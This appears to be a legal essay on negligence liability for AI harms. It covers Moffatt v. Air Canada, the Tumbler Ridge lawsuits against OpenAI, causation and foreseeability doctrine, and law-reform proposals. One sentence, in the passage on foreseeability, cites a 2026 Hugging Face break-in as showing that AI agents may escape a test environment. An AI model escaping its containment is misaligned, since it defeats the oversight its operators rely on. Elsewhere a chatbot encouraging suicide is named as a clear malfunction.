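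In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website.

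Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, the tort of carelessly giving someone false or misleading information on which that person reasonably relies. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

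Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or how it worked. Air Canada did not provide that information, and Rivers in effect inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. If other adjudicators reason the same way, customers will find these claims fairly easy. A court that heard expert evidence might want to know how often the chatbot made mistakes and what testing the airline had done.

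The decision has little authority. The tribunal handles small claims, may accept evidence that a court would exclude, and decided this case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline, which relied on contract terms without producing them. Business Law Today called the ruling a helpful reminder to companies but noted that it was not a court decision. The duty also came from a commercial relationship, which a pedestrian does not have with the operator of a passing robot.

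### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI has admitted that it banned her account because of her concerning use of ChatGPT before the attack. She opened a second one. The victims' lawsuits allege that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report her chats to the police (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

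The plaintiffs sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits, and in September 30 new plaintiffs, including school staff and students, followed them to the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Later that month the province filed its own suit in California, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel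 (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

These plaintiffs could easily identify a defendant, because OpenAI both develops and runs ChatGPT, but they have had to fight over where to sue. OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the American court to dismiss the claims. It argued that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun laws and schools, and because the witnesses and records are there. In a copyright suit by Canadian news publishers, the company had argued that the case belonged in an American court. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal on that point in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, because the right forum depends on each case's connections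 to a place, but the grieving families must still pay to litigate the question.

If a court applied Canadian law, duty of care would be the hardest element. The plaintiffs were strangers to OpenAI, another person did the killing, and the claim is about something the company failed to do. In *Childs v Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a woman whom a drunk guest injured on the road. Bars do owe such a duty, partly because they profit from the drinking and can monitor it. OpenAI resembles a bar in both respects, and the ban is evidence that it had noticed something wrong. But the plaintiffs say OpenAI should have called the police about a customer's private conversations, which goes further than a bar's duty to stop serving. A judge might hesitate to impose that duty on every company that runs a chatbot.

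The standard of care would then depend largely on what OpenAI's staff had read and how they interpreted it. In December 2026 a US federal judge rejected the company's attempt to keep the conversations confidential and ordered it to release the records with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The order gives the plaintiffs evidence about what OpenAI could have known, but no court appears to have decided yet whether the company owed them a duty of care.

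## Proving causation and foreseeability when an AI system is opaque

### The but-for test

A plaintiff who proves that a developer was careless still has to prove that the carelessness caused her injury. The British Columbia Law Institute thought opaque automated decisions could make fault and causation very hard, perhaps impossible, to prove, and cited page 117 of Thomasen's chapter in support.

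The leading Canadian case on causation is *Clements v Clements* (2012). A man was riding an overloaded motorcycle too fast, with his wife as passenger, when a nail came out of the rear tyre and they crashed. His wife suffered a severe brain injury. To win, she had to show that she probably would not have been injured if he had ridden carefully. The Supreme Court of Canada told judges to apply this but-for test with "robust" common sense and not to require scientific proof of exactly what the defendant's negligence contributed.

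The result is all or nothing. Suppose a delivery robot swerves into a cyclist in heavy rain, causing her $200,000 in losses, and a judge finds that its developer was careless to skip wet-weather testing. If that testing had a 40 per cent chance of preventing the collision, she would probably have been hurt anyway, so she gets nothing. If the chance was 60 per cent, she gets the full $200,000.

Either figure would depend on the test reproducing the fault, the engineers noticing it, and their repair working. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, assuming the one before it did, the overall chance would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, which is barely enough. At 75 per cent each, it would drop to 42 per cent and the claim would fail. Judges seldom do this arithmetic, but a defence lawyer can challenge each step.

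### Why the evidence is hard to get

The cyclist's expert would first need to know whether the fault lay in the camera, the software that identifies obstacles, the training data or the operator's settings, and even the software's designers may be unable to tell.

Secrecy also makes causation and foreseeability harder to prove. Without the source code, the Houston teachers could not find out how the scoring system had rated them, and nobody independent could test it. The teachers were not suing in negligence, but an injured plaintiff would need the same kind of evidence.

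Canadian courts can protect trade secrets in a lawsuit, so secrecy is a weak excuse for a developer to refuse disclosure altogether. Each side may use documents it obtains from the other only for that case, and a judge can seal sensitive records. Disclosure still has limits, because before trial the plaintiff's lawyer can question the company's witness about facts but cannot demand an opinion on why certain data led to a harmful output, and perhaps nobody at the company knows.

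Opacity is less of an obstacle to proving causation than it seems, because the but-for test depends on what would have happened if the defendant had taken care, not on how the software produced its output. Suppose the cyclist claims instead that the developer left out a rule requiring the robot to stop when rain obscures its camera. An expert could replay the recorded sensor data a thousand times with the rule and a thousand times without it. If the robot hit her in every run without the rule and in only 300 runs with it, she would have good evidence of causation even though nobody could explain the swerve. This method works only if someone kept the data and the right version of the software. It also works better for a missing safeguard than for a missing test, because a simulation can't show what engineers would have done with test results they never had.

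English lawyers have reached a similar view. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The but-for test remains decisive despite AI's opacity, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The taskforce's statement covers only unintended harm and binds no court in England and Wales or in Canada, though Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that English judges will find it persuasive.

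The Taskforce accepted that sometimes nobody can establish what would have happened with proper care. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, it suggested that experts could run simulations comparing different inputs or safeguards. It also suggested that where a defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty, the court could draw inferences against the defendant or treat the plaintiff's evidence more generously. A rule like that would help the cyclist if the developer had deleted the robot's logs, and it would give developers a reason to keep logs.

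### When several defendants may be responsible

In *Clements*, the court left a narrow exception to the but-for test. If two hunters carelessly fire at the same moment and one bullet hits a hiker, she cannot prove that either hunter probably shot her, because the odds are even. A Canadian court may hold both liable for "material contribution to risk" if each was negligent, each could have caused the injury, and the hiker is not to blame for the missing proof.

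An AI case could fit this pattern if two suppliers carelessly sent faulty updates to the same robot on the same night and either update could have made it swerve. But the exception does not help the plaintiff if the robot might have swerved even if no one had been careless, and fault by several defendants is not enough for it to apply. According to the British Columbia Law Institute, no Canadian court had used the exception to decide a negligence case between *Clements* and April 2024.

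English courts have been somewhat more willing to relax the rule. In *Fairchild* (2002), where the limits of medical science made but-for causation impossible to prove, the House of Lords accepted proof that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk of injury. Judges have not extended that approach beyond personal injury. English law also recognises "material contribution to damage", for cases in which several careless parties contributed to one harm but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply this to AI. It might suit an accident to which a poor camera, sparse training data and a careless operator all contributed, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that each party was careless.

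### From res ipsa loquitur to a proposed inference

Courts could once infer negligence from an unexplained accident under *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". A passer-by hit by a barrel that fell from a warehouse window, for example, did not have to find out who had dropped it. A court could make the inference if the defendant had sole control of the thing that caused the harm, such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence, and there was no evidence of exactly how this one had happened. The defendant then lost unless it offered an explanation consistent with reasonable care.

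The Supreme Court of Canada ended the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") in *Fontaine v British Columbia* (1998), calling it "more confusing than helpful". Judges now weigh circumstantial and direct evidence together and decide whether the plaintiff has made out a case that the defendant must answer. The British Columbia committee feared this would not be enough for AI, because the plaintiff would still need some evidence of a particular careless act and its link to the harm.

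Its first solution was to make the developer of the complete system either explain the system's behaviour before trial or disclose enough for others to work out a theory. If the developer did neither, the court could infer that all the defendants had been negligent, except any that proved it had taken care. People who responded to the consultation objected that such disclosure might be technically impossible or might breach confidentiality agreements with suppliers. They also pointed out that a company that had bought an opaque component might understand it no better than the plaintiff.

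The committee dropped the special disclosure duty. Recommendation 5 of the final report would instead let a judge infer, after hearing all the evidence, that the defendants' lack of care caused the harm. There are three conditions:

1. The plaintiff has proved that the AI system's output caused the harm, whether the system worked alone or as part of something larger.
2. The evidence as a whole neither shows that the defendants took reasonable care nor provides an explanation of the system's behaviour that is consistent with such care.
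3. Because of the system's characteristics, it would be unreasonable to expect the plaintiff to identify the particular acts or omissions, and the particular defendants, that caused the harm.

A defendant avoids liability by showing that it took reasonable care in its own role. For example, the robot's developer might do so by producing its test records, while an operator that ignored the manual would remain liable. Nobody has to explain how the software works to win, which answers the complaint about components bought from other companies.

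The committee said it was not reversing the burden of proof, because doing so in every AI case would come close to strict liability. In practice the difference may be small, since a defendant that offers no evidence of care is likely to lose once the plaintiff has met the first and third conditions. That seems fair where the defendant has the records and the plaintiff does not. The committee also compared its proposal to the exception in *Clements*, but the comparison is loose, because that exception applies only to defendants already proved careless.

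Recommendation 5 would help a plaintiff more when there is no estimate of the chance that a precaution would have prevented the injury than when the estimate is low. If the evidence shows that wet-weather testing had only a 40 per cent chance of preventing the cyclist's injury, a judge has a reason not to infer that the lack of testing caused the collision. If the developer kept no records and no expert can estimate the chance, the judge could infer causation.

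### Two other ways to ease the burden

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a more detailed scheme, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a "high-risk" system even before the injured person had sued. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty. The order could also have covered a supplier that was not a defendant, which would have helped people in the position of the Houston teachers.

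The proposal also included a presumption of causation. To rely on it, the injured person had to establish the defendant's fault, show that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and prove that the output led to the damage. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove. "Reasonably likely" may be an easier standard than "more likely than not", so the cyclist might have met it with a 40 per cent probability. However, the developer could have used the same figure to rebut the presumption.

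The committee considered this scheme too rigid because it required judges to draw conclusions they might not think justified. Mishcon de Reya notes that the EU has since dropped the directive. Its companion, the new directive on defective products, does not require claimants to prove fault, but they must still show that the defect caused the damage. Under the Commission's draft, a claimant who faced excessive technical difficulty could rely on a presumption that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, after showing that this was likely.

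Ramakrishnan proposes that American negligence law borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could put her case to a jury without expert evidence that the developer had been careless. A model would count as malfunctioning if it did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encouraged a user to commit suicide would meet both tests.

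One of his reasons is that plaintiffs may struggle to find an expert willing to testify. Many independent testers used to work at the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to their models.

The proposal addresses only breach, so the plaintiff would still have to prove causation. The family of someone who died after talking to a chatbot would need to show that the death would probably not have happened without the chatbot's encouragement. The doctrine would also help little with subtler errors. A medical system that rates a patient's cancer risk at 8 per cent when the correct figure is 15 has not obviously malfunctioned. In Canada, where judges decide most civil cases without a jury, a judge could probably already reach Ramakrishnan's result by treating outrageous behaviour as circumstantial evidence under *Fontaine*.

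### What counts as a foreseeable harm

A plaintiff can prove carelessness and causation and still lose because the harm was too remote, meaning that it was not a reasonably foreseeable result of the breach. In *Mustapha v Culligan* (2008), a man found a dead fly in an unopened bottle of drinking water and developed a serious depressive illness. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the supplier's carelessness had caused the illness but ruled against him, because the supplier could not reasonably have foreseen such a reaction in a person of ordinary resilience. Foreseeability requires a "real risk" of the harm, which is more than a possibility but less than a probability.

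Whether harm was foreseeable can depend heavily on how broadly a judge describes the risk. In *Rankin's Garage v J.J.* (2018), a garage left a car unlocked with the keys in the ashtray. A teenager stole the car and crashed it, badly injuring his passenger. Any garage owner could foresee that someone might steal an unlocked car, but the Supreme Court asked whether this one should have foreseen that someone would get hurt in the stolen car. It found too little evidence of that, so the garage owed the passenger no duty of care.

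Emergent behaviour makes it more important how specifically the accident is described. A developer almost certainly could not have foreseen that its robot would mistake a wet yellow raincoat for a road marking, but it could have foreseen that the robot might misread something in the rain and hit someone. The British Columbia Law Institute cites page 113 of Thomasen's chapter for the point that the variables affecting AI risk tend to confound foreseeability as courts usually understand it.

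Some writers think an AI system's opacity defeats the plaintiff's claim. Bathaee argues that a reasonable person cannot foresee what even the system's creator could not. The legal scholars Benhamou and Ferland add that nobody can know which precautions would have been enough if the ways a system might cause harm are unpredictable. The Institute thought that, under *Rankin's Garage*, the owner of Bathaee's hypothetical share-trading program would probably not be liable to investors who lost money when the program manipulated the market.

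Deliberate misuse is easier to foresee because it is human behaviour. The Institute, citing the work of its committee member Cynthia Khoo, calls intentional misuse an especially acute problem on online platforms, which people can easily use to spread misinformation or stir up discord. Canadian courts have held manufacturers liable for failing to take inexpensive precautions against fairly obvious misuse, but not where someone recklessly ignored the instructions.

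### Treating unpredictability as a known risk

The committee responded to Bathaee that developers and operators know their systems may do unexpected things. Under recommendation 6, a court would ask whether they should have foreseen the risk that the system "might behave unpredictably to cause harm in an unknown manner". The committee called such risks "known unknowns", citing page 118 of Thomasen's chapter. The court would consider what people knew about the system at the relevant time, its intended use, and other uses that were known or predictable. The committee was concerned that otherwise someone hurt by a machine would have less protection than someone who suffered the same injury from a careless person.

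A research organisation wanted courts to consider everything known about the system by the time of the accident, to encourage companies to keep monitoring it. The committee rejected this because it thought it unfair to judge a developer's original design by facts that emerged later. Companies would still have to warn users about dangers they discovered after release. The cutoff date for what was known matters because the field changes quickly. After the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, a developer could hardly argue that the risk of agents escaping from a test environment was far-fetched.

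In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) gives another reason to reject the defence. Opacity and unpredictability result from what Abungu calls "abstraction choices", the decisions engineers make about what to specify and what to leave out. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies water and beans as the inputs and coffee as the output, but ignores where the beans come from. A developer who trains a large neural network specifies a goal and lets the training process determine how the network reaches it, usually because this is more accurate than a simpler program that people could understand. Abungu argues that it would be unfair for the developer to benefit from that choice and then use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

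Choosing an opaque system is not necessarily careless, because a simple program that people can follow may be unable to do the job, or may be less accurate and injure more patients. But a developer that knew its system was unpredictable could foresee surprises, whatever its reasons for building it that way, so Abungu's conclusion does not depend on the choice being careless.

Abungu would change American law at the duty stage. Courts in some states, including New York, examine the particular facts closely before recognising a duty, and may dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. If a hospital's AI agent wrongly moved a heart patient down the surgery list and the patient died as a result, the developer could argue that nobody would have anticipated that precise scheduling error. Under Abungu's rule, it would be enough that the patient suffered a personal injury through the agent's misuse,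 misalignment or malfunction. The developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care or that the death was too remote. The proposal is relevant to Canada because the passenger in *Rankin's Garage* lost at the duty stage.

### Would every AI harm become foreseeable?

If developers should expect their AI systems to behave in unexpected ways, they can almost never argue that a physical injury by a machine such as a delivery robot was unforeseeable. This is not very troubling, because drivers can't predict their next accident in detail either, but they know that careless driving may hurt people. A developer would still avoid liability if it had taken reasonable care or if the injury would have happened anyway.

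The limits in recommendation 6 also exclude some harms. For example, running into someone is a known risk of a delivery robot's intended use, but publishing a customer's medical records is not, unless the developer had given the robot access to them.

The American scholars Esper and Keating argue that liability for something nobody can foresee will not make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that compensation matters too and that broader liability might encourage developers to build more transparent systems. But many precautions also work without anyone knowing what will go wrong. A low speed limit, an emergency stop button or a trial on a few quiet streets makes a robot less dangerous whatever causes it to swerve.

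The objection is strongest for general-purpose models. People use them for almost anything, so "intended use" and "predictable alternate uses" rule out very little. But A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce thinks the developer of such a model is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, partly because so many possible uses make it difficult to show that any particular one was foreseeable. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the British Columbia committee's. A company that sells a model for every purpose has chosen not to limit its uses, and on the committee's approach it should expect some of them to go wrong.

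According to Stevens & Bolton, the Taskforce also considers developers generally unlikely to be liable for what bad actors do with their systems, unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would presumably rely on the second exception if an English court heard their claims.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely a court is to hold its developer liable for what it does autonomously. The Taskforce also acknowledged that at high levels of autonomy, courts might struggle to impose liability on AI providers unless tort law develops further. Both may be true, because when no user is making the decisions, the developer is the natural defendant, but the plaintiff has no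 human mistake to point to.
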